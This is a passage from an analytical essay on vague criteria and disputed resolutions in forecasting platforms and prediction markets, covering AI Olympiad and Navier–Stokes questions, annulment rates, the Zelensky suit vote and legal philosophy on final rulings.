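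None of these readings has many borderline cases of its own. The market diverged from Manifold's largely because its author relied on two organisations to report a result, although both had their own entry conditions. When a source disappears, as Papers With Code did, the question is left without an answer. Relying on these organisations was worse in a way, because a source that doesn't mention the event can look like evidence that it never happened.

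Traders had noticed the gap in prices before the contest. One on Manifold pointed out that real-money markets were at about 30% when Manifold was at 70%, and another guessed that the real-money markets were "probably about an open source AI". If that was the only difference, the prices implied a 43% chance that a gold-winning AI would be open source, since 0.7 × 0.43 is about 0.3. Averaging the two prices to get a 50% forecast of AI gold would have mixed two events, one a special case of the other. The words "open source" did not appear in Polymarket's rules, so a trader had to follow the links to find the condition.

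Kalshi's rule left slightly more room for a Yes. It required an AI to have "won the gold medal", with the outcome "verified from" the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets. Either organisation could in principle have confirmed that Google's model reached a gold score without awarding it anything. But Kalshi's rule joined the two verifiers with "and", while Polymarket's accepted "either", so a statement from XTX Markets alone might not have been enough for Kalshi.

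### A price that fell after perfect scores

On 12 November 2025, nearly four months after Google's and OpenAI's results, Polymarket opened a market for 2026 with the same wording and new dates. The launch was the best opportunity to correct the source, because nobody had yet bet on the new market and the problem was already visible in the old one.

The price of Yes was 61% in May 2026 on a copy of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, and buyers paid 82 cents in June, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. The contest took place in Shanghai from 10 to 20 July, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems scored a perfect 42. Official IMO graders verified the scores of two of them, from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Despite these results, Yes was down to between 15% and 22% in August.

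A commentary on Polymarket's page attributes the low price to the difference between a benchmark result and official participation. No AI had registered as a contestant, and only high-school students under 20 can register. But this was also true in June, when people were paying 82 cents. Some June buyers probably expected AIs to get excellent scores, which they did, and didn't think hard about who would have to certify them. Others may have expected one of the named sources to endorse a winner, and lost confidence when neither had done so a few weeks after the contest.

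The prices are weak evidence about either group. Only about $10,000 had changed hands by August, and two of the June purchases at 82 cents were for $10.10 and $3.02. Even so, the fall is very hard to explain if traders were forecasting how well AI would do in the exam. The market's deadline is 31 December 2026, so an announcement from the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize could still change how it resolves. If somebody disputes the outcome, token holders may have to vote.

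Changing one sentence would have avoided most of this. A market that resolved Yes if official IMO graders confirmed a score at or above the gold threshold would have had an answer on 21 July 2025 and again in July 2026. It would still have needed rules about time limits and repeated attempts, but Christiano had already written those.

### Navier–Stokes with and without an outside force

People agreed on what the exam was in the Olympiad markets, but they disagreed about which mathematical statement counted as the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speeds.

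The official statement, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lets a solver prove any one of four claims. Two are that flows with no outside force stay smooth, either in unlimited space or in a repeating box. The other two are that a flow can break down in one of these settings, and to prove either of these the solver may add a smooth outside force. But many mathematicians meant the unforced equations when they talked about the problem.

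This difference became important in September 2026. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of breakdown with an outside force, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Fefferman's statement explicitly allows a force, so a question that asked whether AI would solve "the Millennium Prize problem as officially stated" should count the proof. A question that asked only about "the Navier–Stokes problem" could reasonably mean either version. Both versions are mathematically exact, and there is no series of slightly weaker forces along which a proof gradually stops being a solution. A question writer could choose between them by adding the word "unforced" or a link to the official statement.

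*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (Tao, 2026) discusses a proof of breakdown without outside force, which the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released on 20 November. The proof also meets the official statement, because a force of zero is smooth. That ended the argument about which version AI had to solve but made the word "AI" harder to apply. The November proof dealt with the version that many mathematicians cared about, but two people had produced it with a great deal of help from AI, whereas the September proof of the more permissive version came from a large team of agents.

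Someone who requires both an unforced problem and an AI working alone could therefore answer No after both proofs, while someone who requires only one of these could answer Yes. Whether a force is allowed depends on which of two meanings the question has, but the amount of human direction allowed is a matter of degree, so vagueness causes trouble there. Some of the evidence is also disputed. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. A record of who knew what could settle this dispute, but not how much human guidance "solved by AI" permits.

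The Riemann hypothesis is also a Millennium Prize problem, but the proof that djbinder and Zvi describe doesn't easily settle a question about AI solving any of the seven. Alpöge produced it with Claude models, so it raises the same doubt about human direction. A question closing at the end of October depends on whether the forced version of Navier–Stokes counts, while one closing at the end of the year may depend on how much the mathematicians contributed.

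A question writer could try to avoid both arguments by waiting for the Clay Institute to award its prize. But the institute's rules require a solution to appear in a suitable publication, and the institute can make an award only after at least two years have passed and the solution has gained general acceptance. A market on whether Clay will pay for an AI solution by the end of 2026 would resolve No even if every mathematician accepted the September proof. Like the Olympiad markets that relied on the AIMO Prize, it would depend on a prize's rules as well as on what AI had achieved.

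## Questions ruled ambiguous or annulled

Annulment is the closest thing in forecasting to higher-order vagueness. As in the exam example, resolvers have to draw two lines instead of one, and people start to argue about whether a case is unclear enough to annul.

Two traders discussing Manifold's essay on N/A disagreed about which of two markets should resolve that way. One market asked whether Google Search would include a chatbot, and confusion over "by" and "at" made both Yes and No defensible. The other was on a baseball game that bad weather had delayed by a day. The first trader expected N/A for the baseball game, which was moot, but not for the chatbot, which was still worth asking about. The second trader wanted the reverse. They agreed about what had happened in both cases, but they seem to have disagreed partly about whether N/A is for moot questions or badly worded ones, which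 a platform can settle in its rules.

### The written tests

Metaculus annuls a question when "reality is clear but the question is not", and gives three common grounds: the criteria don't cover what happened, an assumption behind the question turned out to be false, or the question had no workable way to resolve No. Administrators can still resolve a question if they find a reading that is "clearly an appropriate fit" for the text. The boundary between resolution and annulment therefore depends on the word "clearly", which is as vague as "definitely".

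Manifold's three moderators answer an unclear question only if they all think it is "skewed far enough towards one interpretation", and "far enough" is a matter of degree. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* is even looser, warning that abandoned markets with "vague criteria might be resolved N/A".

Under UMA's *UMIP 107*, token holders voting on a Polymarket question can choose an even split if the answer "cannot be determined". That phrase could cover vague wording as well as missing evidence, but Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3* interprets it narrowly. It says that mere "controversy or disagreement is not enough" and that even a badly written market should resolve on the facts. If an outcome on Kalshi "cannot be determined" because of "missing data or another contingency", the exchange decides on a "fair payout allocation".

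The same defect can therefore lead to opposite results. The problem in the market on Zelensky's jacket was the meaning of "suit", not missing evidence. That makes the market a good candidate for annulment under Metaculus's test, whereas under the Polymarket guide's test the token holders were right to choose an outcome.

A platform can avoid words like "clearly" by listing exact conditions for withholding an answer, but traders may still contest the result. Kalshi's market on whether Khamenei would leave office had a clause covering his death, so it settled at the last price before he died. DeFi Rate reports that many traders still expected it to resolve Yes when he was killed in February 2026. Trading had continued while rumours spread, and one well-known trader wanted Kalshi to cancel every trade made between the first attack and the pause in trading. Kalshi reimbursed fees and net losses,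 though its rules did not require it to.

### The Loebner silver medal

Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) on 24 September, two years after the last Loebner contest, when the prize was no longer offered. The question closed on 27 October. Five people made forecasts, and the median was July 2031 when the question resolved as Ambiguous. The separate label "Annulled" didn't exist yet, but it would probably fit better today because the facts were clear enough and the question assumed that the contest would continue.

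Resolving the question as "after 2100" was also defensible, since the question allowed such dates and a prize that has stopped running will presumably never award a medal. But that would have rewarded forecasters for predicting the end of a contest, when the question was about AI. Someone could also have revived the prize.

Metaculus's policy on defunct sources helps explain why the weak AGI question stayed open even though it relies on the same medal. A "functional equivalent" can replace a source that was only a way of measuring something else, but not an organisation whose own actions are the subject of the question. No other contest can award the Loebner silver medal, but the weak AGI question only requires a system "of the type that would win" it, and such a system need not enter. Administrators might still annul the question if they decide that no other Turing test is similar enough.

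### Two annulled AI questions

Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) asked whether people could do this through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. It had 1,298 forecasters, who put the chance at 75%. Metaculus annulled it on 30 January 2025, twenty days after it opened and two days before forecasts were due for a spot score (a score based on forecasts at one set time). Eleven months remained, so the problem can't have been a close call at the deadline. One forecaster later called it a favourite question of the year and regretted losing it, but blamed the lack of "carve-outs and caveats" in the text.

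The other question, Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans*, had been running for much longer. It was about making Metaculus forecasts, and its 185 forecasters had a median of August 2032 when it was annulled. "Better than humans" could mean better than a typical user, the best individual, or the pooled forecast of everyone on the site, which are very different standards. A narrower question, on whether an AI system would beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030, stood at 98%.

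### How often it happens

Published rates vary widely, mostly because they count different things.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues compared Metaculus with 1,499 questions written by AI agents. An expert then checked 100 of the AI-written questions by hand. The estimates from LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and forecasting, come from comments on the August 2024 post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is still harmful*.

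| What the figure counts | Rate | Questions and period |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus questions annulled | About 8% | Historical rate for the platform |
| AI-written questions that the expert would annul | 3% | 100 questions, October to December 2025 |
| AI-written questions that an automated resolver annulled | 0.3% | 1,499 questions, same period |
| Polymarket markets that reach a vote | About 1.5% | Shepstone's figure for the platform |
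| Polymarket markets with ambiguous resolutions | 0.3% to 1% | A commenter's estimate for a year, from over 1,000 markets |
| AI questions on Metaculus with significant ambiguity | 33% | Another commenter's guess, 2024 |
| AI questions on Manifold with significant ambiguity | 66% | The same commenter's guess, 2024 |

The last two rows are the only ones about AI, and both are one commenter's guesses. The commenter counted an ambiguity as significant if it changed their own forecast by more than 10%, which is a much lower threshold than annulment. Their main example was benchmark questions that don't specify whether a system can search the web or take a majority vote over several attempts. They thought halving the rate would be quite easy but reaching 5% would be hard.

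The comparison between Metaculus and the AI-written questions is also weak. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9% from three annulments in 100 questions, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rate could be as high as Metaculus's. Their questions ran for less than three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise. A US government shutdown had stopped the data for one of the three annulled questions, and the sources named in the other two didn't publish the required figures, so none was a borderline case in the philosophical sense.

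The annulment rate also depends on the resolver. The automated system used three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which on their own would not have annulled any questions. All five annulments came from Claude Opus 4.5, the tiebreaker on the 131 questions where the Gemini agents disagreed. Two of the Gemini agents had identical instructions but disagreed with each other 70 times. The system annulled only one of the three questions that the human expert would have annulled.

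Many flawed questions never cause trouble, because a vague criterion does no harm if the outcome is nowhere near its borderline cases. Other experts judged 12 of 149 AI-written questions, about 8%, to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed and unlikely to resolve successfully. The samples are small, but one would expect this share to be higher than the share annulled. Annulment rates, however, leave out questions that resolve on a technicality. According to a comment on the earlier LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, it isn't uncommon for a Metaculus resolution to differ from a fairly clear common-sense answer.

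### Whether 5% is tolerable

The 2024 post was about a Polymarket market on Venezuela's presidential election. The rules made "official information from Venezuela" the primary source but also mentioned a consensus of credible reporting. Nicolás Maduro's government declared that he had won, and the opposition published more credible figures showing that he had lost. Maduro's price fell from 84% to 57%. The market, which had $6.15 million bet on it, resolved to his opponent on 6 August. Metaculus resolved its own question to Maduro.

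People also disagreed about whether the Polymarket rules were unclear. One commenter thought they plainly favoured Maduro, since they put official information first. The post's author would have chosen Maduro too, but replied that a price of 84% showed that others found the wording unclear.

Another commenter thought it was fine for about 5% of markets to end in dispute, because traders can price in the risk. The author compared such a market to a security with a 95% chance of tracking Google's stock and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on the head of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. This didn't trouble the commenter, who reasoned that someone who invests in 10,000 markets might see 500 resolve in surprising ways, but would win about as many of those as they lost.

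Surprises pose little risk to that investor if the stakes are equal and each surprise is an independent coin toss. The typical net gain or loss from the 500 is then about √500, or 22 stakes, which is 0.2% of the total. But surprises aren't always independent. Polymarket and Kalshi named the same two organisations in their 2025 Olympiad markets, so a trader who held Yes in both was exposed to the same problem twice.

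Annulment also makes arbitrage riskier. Suppose one site prices Yes at $0.70 and another prices it at $0.80. A trader can buy Yes on the first site and No on the second for a total of $0.90, and will collect $1 if both sites resolve the question the same way. If the first site annuls and the second resolves Yes, the trader gets back the $0.70 but loses the $0.20 spent on No, which is twice the $0.10 profit the trade was meant to make. Without such trades, prices on the two sites are more likely to differ.

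The most important objection for AI forecasts is that people who only read the prices can't tell why they moved. If the security falls by 10%, Google's prospects may have worsened or Pichai may be going bald. The tolerant commenter replied that stock prices often move for odd reasons and that one can usually find out why. This is less convincing for Venezuela, where the price seems to have moved because of a US statement that the opposition had won, which wasn't an official Venezuelan source. A 5% dispute rate may well be tolerable for somebody with thousands of positions, but someone who relies on one AGI forecast can't average over the others, and AGI questions probably have a much higher risk of dispute.

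### What the price measures

Suppose a question has a 0.60 chance of resolving Yes, a 0.30 chance of resolving No and a 0.10 chance of being annulled. On Manifold, N/A cancels the market and returns everyone's stakes. Someone who buys a Yes share at price p receives $1 with probability 0.60, nothing with probability 0.30, and p with probability 0.10. The fair price satisfies p = 0.60 + 0.10p, so p is 0.60/0.90, or 0.667. If annulment pays 50 cents per share instead, the fair price is 0.60 + 0.05, or 0.65.

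| Treatment of annulled cases | Value for Yes |
|---|---|
| Refund, or no score | 0.667 |
| Half payout | 0.65 |
| Event arguably happened in all of them | 0.70 |
| Event happened in none of them | 0.60 |

The first two rows are prices, and the last two are possible chances of the event itself. Metaculus doesn't use prices, but because it doesn't score annulled questions, a forecaster who wants the best score should also say 66.7%, the chance of Yes given that the question resolves Yes or No. The chance that the question will resolve Yes is 60%, and the chance that the event will happen, in the ordinary sense of the words, could be as high as 70%.

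Kalshi can settle a market at the last traded price, which gives the same 0.667 if the price doesn't change before the end. But once traders are sure a market will settle this way, any price can sustain itself, whether 20 cents or 90, because buyers get back what they paid if it holds.

Refunds cause no distortion if annulment is equally likely whether or not the event happens. In the example, the chance of the event would then be exactly 0.667, and a half payout would pull the price slightly too far towards the middle. Manifold's essay treats N/A as fairest when the ambiguity was equally likely under every outcome. In an extreme failure described in the discussion below the essay, a market on the 2024 US presidential election had no option for Kamala Harris, and moderators decided to annul it only if she won. Since a Harris win would return everyone's stakes, Donald Trump's fair price was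 near 100%, however close the race was.

The same problem explains why Metaculus annuls questions that cannot resolve No. If a question has a 20% chance of resolving Yes and is otherwise annulled, the best forecast is 100%.

AGI questions are likely to have a milder version of this bias, in the opposite direction. If AI progress stalls, the answer is clearly No. Disputes about "unified" or "reliably" arise only once a system comes close to meeting the criteria. Suppose a question with a deadline has a 10% chance of a clear Yes, a 60% chance of a clear No and a 30% chance of annulment, and that AGI has arguably arrived in every annulled case. If annulled trades are refunded, the fair price of Yes is 10/70, or about 14%, while the chance that AGI has at least arguably arrived is 40%. These numbers are invented, and the chance of annulment is probably too high, but they illustrate how a forecast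 can be well calibrated on the questions that get answers and still mislead people about AI.

Refunds can also change how people trade. A commenter on the essay described traders who notice an ambiguity, bet on the reading with the higher payoff without asking the creator, and plan to demand N/A if the creator rules against them. If the demand succeeds, they get their stake back instead of losing it.

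Some Manifold users have proposed "N/A shares", which would pay out if a market was annulled. In the proposal's first example, Yes, No and N/A would trade at 60, 30 and 10 cents, so readers could see the risk of annulment directly. They would still have to judge how many of the annulled cases were ones where the event had arguably happened. Manifold traders gave the proposal a 7% chance of adoption by the end of 2025.

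## Whether resolution committees only choose a precise meaning

A resolver who doesn't annul a disputed question has to answer it. Suppose a robot finishes the model Ferrari with its rear wing twelve degrees askew, and a committee votes two to one that the robot assembled the car "satisfactorily". There are three accounts of what the committee has done.

On the discovery account, the criteria already settled whether twelve degrees was satisfactory, and the committee tried to find the answer. On the choice account, the criteria allowed either answer, and the committee chose one permissible precise meaning of "satisfactorily" after the event. On the declaration account, the assembly is satisfactory because the committee says so.

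The accounts differ on which mistakes a committee can make. If the committee was trying to discover the answer, it may be wrong about the twelve degrees. If it was choosing a meaning, it can't be wrong about the twelve degrees, but it would be wrong to accept a car with no wheels. If it was declaring, it can't be wrong about either.

### A final ruling can still be wrong

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed a similar problem in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He described players who keep their own score and then appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. The score is then what the scorer says it is, in the sense that nobody can challenge it. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it. A cricket scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run counts.

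Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer can't make mistakes, because no other rule determines the correct score. A player who announces the score in this game can only be predicting what the scorer will choose, whereas a player who does so in ordinary cricket is unofficially applying the scoring rule.

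The declaration account fits only questions that make somebody's opinion the criterion, such as the one about image models that depended on "Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Metaculus and Kalshi both make the final decision on how their questions resolve, but this doesn't make the account true of their rulings.

Hart's own view combines the other two accounts. A rule has a core of settled meaning, where the scorer can be right or wrong, and an area of open texture, where the scorer has to choose. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* reads him as accepting that judges have discretion but denying that it is scorer's discretion. Hart also thought a game could survive some bad rulings, but that if they became frequent and the players still accepted them, the players would be playing scorer's discretion instead.

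### A chicken coop and a borderline stranger

Judges routinely decide borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes an English case from 1951, *Garner v Burr*. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they didn't think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court ruled that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of the law, which was meant to protect road surfaces.

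Burr could rely on the principle that courts should convict people only of clearly defined crimes, and the appeal court on the principle that judges should pursue Parliament's purpose. If the law didn't require either principle to prevail, it allowed either verdict until the appeal court set a precedent. The appeal judges seem to have thought the coop was clearly a vehicle, but their confidence doesn't show that the question already had a correct answer. An epistemicist would say that it did, and that either the magistrates or the appeal judges got it wrong.

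The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott (1997) argues that vagueness can't be eliminated from law, so some cases will unavoidably have no answer, and, more tentatively, that these gaps are not trivial. In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), he concludes that judges cannot always decide a case by enforcing rights the parties already have, and that they have a separate duty to settle the dispute. Resolvers have a weaker version of this duty, since many of them can annul a question.

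Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, gives a clearer account of how a judge should choose. After a series of assaults, a town council forbids schoolchildren to accept rides from strangers. Susan accepts a ride from an old lady she has often nodded to but never spoken to, so the lady is a borderline stranger. Soames thinks a court that acquits Susan changes the law by making it more precise, even if the court claims only to interpret it. He thinks the court should follow the council's purpose of preventing assaults rather than its own views on good policy.

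Soames then changes the example so that Susan has never seen the old lady before. An acquittal would still serve the council's purpose, and forecasters could call both acquittals "following the spirit", but this one would contradict the text. Similarly, a resolver who uses the purpose of an AGI question to decide whether a borderline system is "unified" is choosing within the criteria. But if a system plainly fails the robotics clause, a resolver who answers Yes because it is obviously AGI is overriding the criteria.

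In law, choosing a meaning afterwards raises a fairness problem, because Susan had to act before the court decided what "stranger" meant. The court's decision can at least guide people later, but a forecasting question usually closes once the resolver has ruled, so the choice mainly affects people who have already made their forecasts.

Deciding borderline cases may also be dishonest. The philosopher Roy Sorensen claims that judges systematically lie when they do so, but Lanius argues in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?* that he is wrong. The accusation seems fair if a resolver can't tell whether a jacket is a suit but announces the answer as a fact. It doesn't apply if everybody understands that the resolver had to make a decision.

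### What each platform lets its resolvers do

Manifold's rules come closest to the choice account, because they allow a market's creator any defensible reading. Metaculus asks its Resolution Council for the resolution that *best* fits the criteria. That sounds more like discovering an answer than choosing one, because several readings can be permissible but normally only one is best.

Kalshi's treatment of Cardi B's halftime appearance doesn't fit any of the accounts. According to the law firm Steptoe, traders had exchanged more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market and over $10 million on Polymarket's. Polymarket decided that appearing live and in person counted as performing. Kalshi used its discretion to pay something to both sides, without discovering whether she had performed, choosing a meaning for "perform", or declaring an answer.

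### Three votes on a suit

The dispute over Zelensky's clothes is better documented. On 17 April 2025, Polymarket launched a market on whether he would wear a suit, according to Polymarket Guide's *The Suitgate Saga* (2025). In May he wore a dark jacket that some traders considered part of a suit, but UMA token holders decided that it wasn't. Another market would resolve Yes if photographs or video showed him wearing a suit between 22 May and 30 June, but Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions* points out that the rules never defined "suit".

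On 24 June, Zelensky attended a NATO summit in The Hague in a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers, without a tie. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* reports that most media outlets covering the event called the outfit a suit. One member of the UMA community argued that the criteria were about the media's opinion. Another replied that the jacket was the same type as before, and that "clearly nothing has changed".

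The token holders voted three times, and Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the totals.

| Date of dispute | Too early | Yes | No | 50-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | 7.26% | None | None |
| 30 June | 93.76% | 6.00% | 0.24% | None |
| 4 July | 1.30% | 5.44% | 93.25% | 0.02% |

In June, "too early" meant that Zelensky had not yet worn a suit but still could before the deadline, so more than 90% of the voting power in each of the three votes went against calling the outfit a suit. The market resolved No on 8 July.

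Accounts of the dispute usually include a reversal. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market resolved to Yes on 1 July and then flipped to No, and Astral Codex Ten describes voters switching sides several times. The vote totals don't support Astral Codex Ten's description, since Yes never received more than 7.26% in a vote. The Yes on 1 July was therefore probably a proposed answer that somebody then disputed.

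Trading volume reached $242 million, and The Defiant calculates that more than 57% of it came in the last six days. People therefore traded about $138 million after the deadline. They were forecasting how the token holders would classify what Zelensky had worn in June, since the photographs had already been public for over a week.

The 93% majority may reflect the voters' incentive to agree with each other rather than a fact they had discovered. They vote in secret and lose tokens if they end up in the minority. After the ruling on the May outfit, voting No was the obvious way to stay in the majority, even for someone who thought Zelensky had worn a suit. The incentive also helps explain why almost nobody chose the 50-50 option.

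Considering the market's purpose, as Soames recommends, wouldn't have helped much. A reporter had criticised Zelensky in February for not wearing a suit to meet President Trump, and interest in the bet grew from there. The blazer was good evidence for Yes if traders wanted to know whether he would give up military dress, but not if they wanted to know whether he would wear the conventional outfit the reporter had in mind.

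### Mistakes, precedents and reasons

If rulings are attempts at discovery, people should be able to recognise some of them as mistakes. Astral Codex Ten describes an example from March 2025, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Token holders had already decided that an apparent agreement in February didn't count. Holders of Yes then tried again to have the same agreement counted, while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended No two minutes before voting ended, too late to change the result. Polymarket therefore switched its recommendation to Yes, and the final vote was 99% Yes.

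This ruling was final but wrong in the same way as the run given to the batsman who never moved. Polymarket promised new systems and monitoring to prevent a repeat, which suggests that the vote had not made the answer true. The employee's recommendation is harder to classify. It changed because of how people were voting, not because anyone had learned more about the deal.

Other disputed rulings look like ordinary attempts to apply a definition. Polymarket had defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive "intended to establish control" over part of the country. In January 2026, American forces captured President Maduro, and the US government announced that it would "run the country", then backed away from that statement. The market resolved No. Any disagreement with that answer would be about American intentions, and further evidence could settle it, so even a heated dispute doesn't prove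 that the case was borderline.

The use of precedent gives more support to the choice account. If a ruling chooses a meaning, later resolvers have a reason to keep it so that the word's meaning doesn't change, whereas if it is a discovery, they should treat it as evidence and abandon it when they find better evidence. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* reports that token holders carried their definition of "suit" from one market to the next, and that such a definition can prevail even if media opinion later turns against it. Similarly, after one market resolved that Elon Musk had joined DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, voters on a later market about his departure took this as settled, although one could argue that he never formally joined.

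But token holders can vote the same way without agreeing on what a suit is. Some may have thought a suit needs a tie, some may have found the blazer too stylised, and others may only have been following the May ruling. The Polymarket Guide archive defines a suit as a matching jacket and trousers of the same material, but adds that people "typically" wear them with a dress shirt and "often" with a tie. It doesn't specify how to classify an outfit that matches but is otherwise unusual.

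Similar questions have also been resolved by different standards. Polymarket's rules for a motor race in Detroit and for New York's Democratic mayoral primary both allowed a consensus of credible reporting to settle the market. The token holders who vote on disputes insisted on official confirmation for the race, while the primary market resolved without it. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because nobody disputed the primary market's resolution, so the token holders never ruled on it.

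A market on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026 is more troubling. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May and disclosed this on 1 June. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 98.6% of the voting power supported No. That answer makes sense only if the evidence, as well as the sale, had to appear before the deadline. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* describes a statement that Polymarket had issued in another disputed market, allowing information from after the deadline. The two markets' rules may have differed, but "sell" wasn't vague here, so nobody needed to make it more precise.

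### One case at a time

Even when a committee does choose, it usually chooses less than a precise meaning, because it settles only the case in front of it. A precisification, in the philosopher's sense, would settle every possible case.

In the exam from the discussion of higher-order vagueness, scores of 78 to 81 were borderline, so an exact pass mark could be anything from 78 to 82. If a committee rules that a score of 80 passes, it excludes pass marks of 81 and 82 but leaves 78, 79 and 80. A later ruling that 79 fails would leave only 80. These two rulings would settle the pass mark because the scores form a single scale. Soames points out that a word like "neglect" depends on many things, such as food, safety and schooling, and that strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. "Well-designed" in the AGI questions is similar, so a few rulings on individual Turing tests would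 leave a huge number of possible definitions.

Most AI questions won't get a second ruling. Once administrators accept a system for the strong AGI question, the question closes, and they never have to say whether they would have accepted a slightly worse one.

Consistency becomes a problem when a committee makes many rulings. The trader who argued that nothing had changed since May relied on the principle that similar outfits should get the same verdict. Applied to a long enough series of outfits, each slightly more formal than the last, this principle would require a No even for an ordinary business suit. To avoid this, the committee must at some point treat two nearly identical outfits differently. Endicott accepts that courts, too, cannot always treat like cases alike.

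### Committees on credit defaults

Financial markets have had a similar problem with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt. Committees of major market participants vote on whether a default or similar event has occurred. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by the political economist Andrew Hall, reports criticism of this process for opacity, possible conflicts of interest and inconsistent outcomes. The industry association openly acknowledged the difficulties in its own 2024 review. Professional committees therefore face similar complaints to UMA.

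Conflicts of interest are worse if the choice account is right. When a ruling answers a factual question, outsiders can compare it with the facts and may notice that a member has voted for personal gain. In a borderline case, both answers are permissible, so a corrupt vote can look like an honest one. Outsiders can then only look for patterns across rulings, which is difficult if the committee gives no reasons.

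On UMA, the top ten voters hold about 6.5 million tokens, roughly 30% of the number that take part in an average vote. All UMA tokens together were worth about $95 million at the time of the suit dispute, much less than the market's trading volume, though that volume overstates what a corrupt voter could win because traders can buy and sell the same shares many times. The Defiant found no proof of manipulation. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, argues that token holders want to keep the system honest because manipulation would make their tokens worthless.

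### Disputes about the committee's authority

A committee whose decision is final can end an argument about the word "satisfactorily", but the rules that set its powers also contain vague terms, such as "clearly" in Metaculus's rule on flawed questions and "fundamental intent" in Polymarket's rule on clarifications.

Soames notes the same difficulty in criminal law. Some courts follow a rule of leniency, under which they convict only if the defendant's action is a clear case of the offence. They must then judge which cases are clear, but there may be borderline cases of being a clear case, which is higher-order vagueness in the strict sense. Soames adds that it can be vague whether the rule applies at all.

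The Cardi B dispute became an argument of this kind, moving from the meaning of "perform" to Kalshi's authority. Kalshi had discretion over ambiguities that its rules didn't address, but the rules did address dancing on stage without singing, so one could argue that Kalshi had to decide whether she sang. A trader who had bet on Yes complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator, and asked for about $3,700. The regulator emphasised that prediction markets operate under their own rulebooks, which it doesn't write.

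Hart thought that this kind of regress must end with somebody fallible, because no system can provide a correction for every possible breach of its rules. He didn't consider this a paradox, since a court can settle doubts about its own powers as long as most uses of those powers raise no doubt. The same seems true of resolution committees. They stop the regress because people accept their authority, even if the disputed words remain as vague as before.

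A platform's authority is harder to accept when the question is about the platform. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket would launch its American exchange that year. The company opened the exchange to a small group of testers in November, and traders disagreed about whether it was now "live". The Polymarket Guide archive lists a precedent under which access limited to testers doesn't count as a public launch. But Polymarket could have made the answer obvious by letting in more people, and it had the power to clarify the question.

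### Forecasting the resolver

Hart conceded that when a rule doesn't settle a case, a guarded prediction of what the court will do is often the most useful thing anyone can say about the law. Forecasters are in the same position when a question's criteria don't settle the outcome, so their forecasts partly reflect how they expect the resolver to rule. Hall warns that when the resolver is unreliable, prices become a "murky mix" of the chance of the event and traders' beliefs about the ruling.

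Suppose an AI question has a 30% chance of ending in a clear Yes, a 40% chance of a clear No and a 30% chance of a borderline case. If the resolver would answer Yes in 80% of the borderline cases, the right forecast is 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.80, or 54%. If the resolver would answer Yes in only 20% of them, the right forecast is 36%. Two forecasters who agree about the future of AI could therefore differ by 18 percentage points because they expect the resolver to treat borderline cases differently.

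In the suit market, Yes never traded above 20 cents during the final window, despite the headlines that used the word "suit", because traders were following the earlier votes. This was good forecasting, but anyone who read the price as the chance that Zelensky had worn a suit would have misunderstood it.

Prices can also influence the ruling they are supposed to predict. The Polymarket Guide archive describes an attempt to resolve a market on Tesla's driverless taxis as Yes, based on an event from weeks earlier. It treats the low price at the time, around 10 cents, as a sign that people didn't think the event qualified. Voters may also settle a market early when it trades near 99.8%. This is harmless when the answer is obvious, but in a borderline case traders are trying to predict the vote while voters look to the price for guidance, and neither group needs to think hard about the criteria.

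Under UMA's voting procedure, traders can try to predict the vote as well as the event. An answer needs 65% of the vote, and if no answer reaches that threshold, the token holders vote again. According to the archive, if "too early" has 60% and Yes has 40%, the next round will probably move to Yes, and one large holder who changes sides can decide the result. A trader who anticipates such a shift may make money without knowing anything more about the event.

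### Sample cases, experts and AI judges

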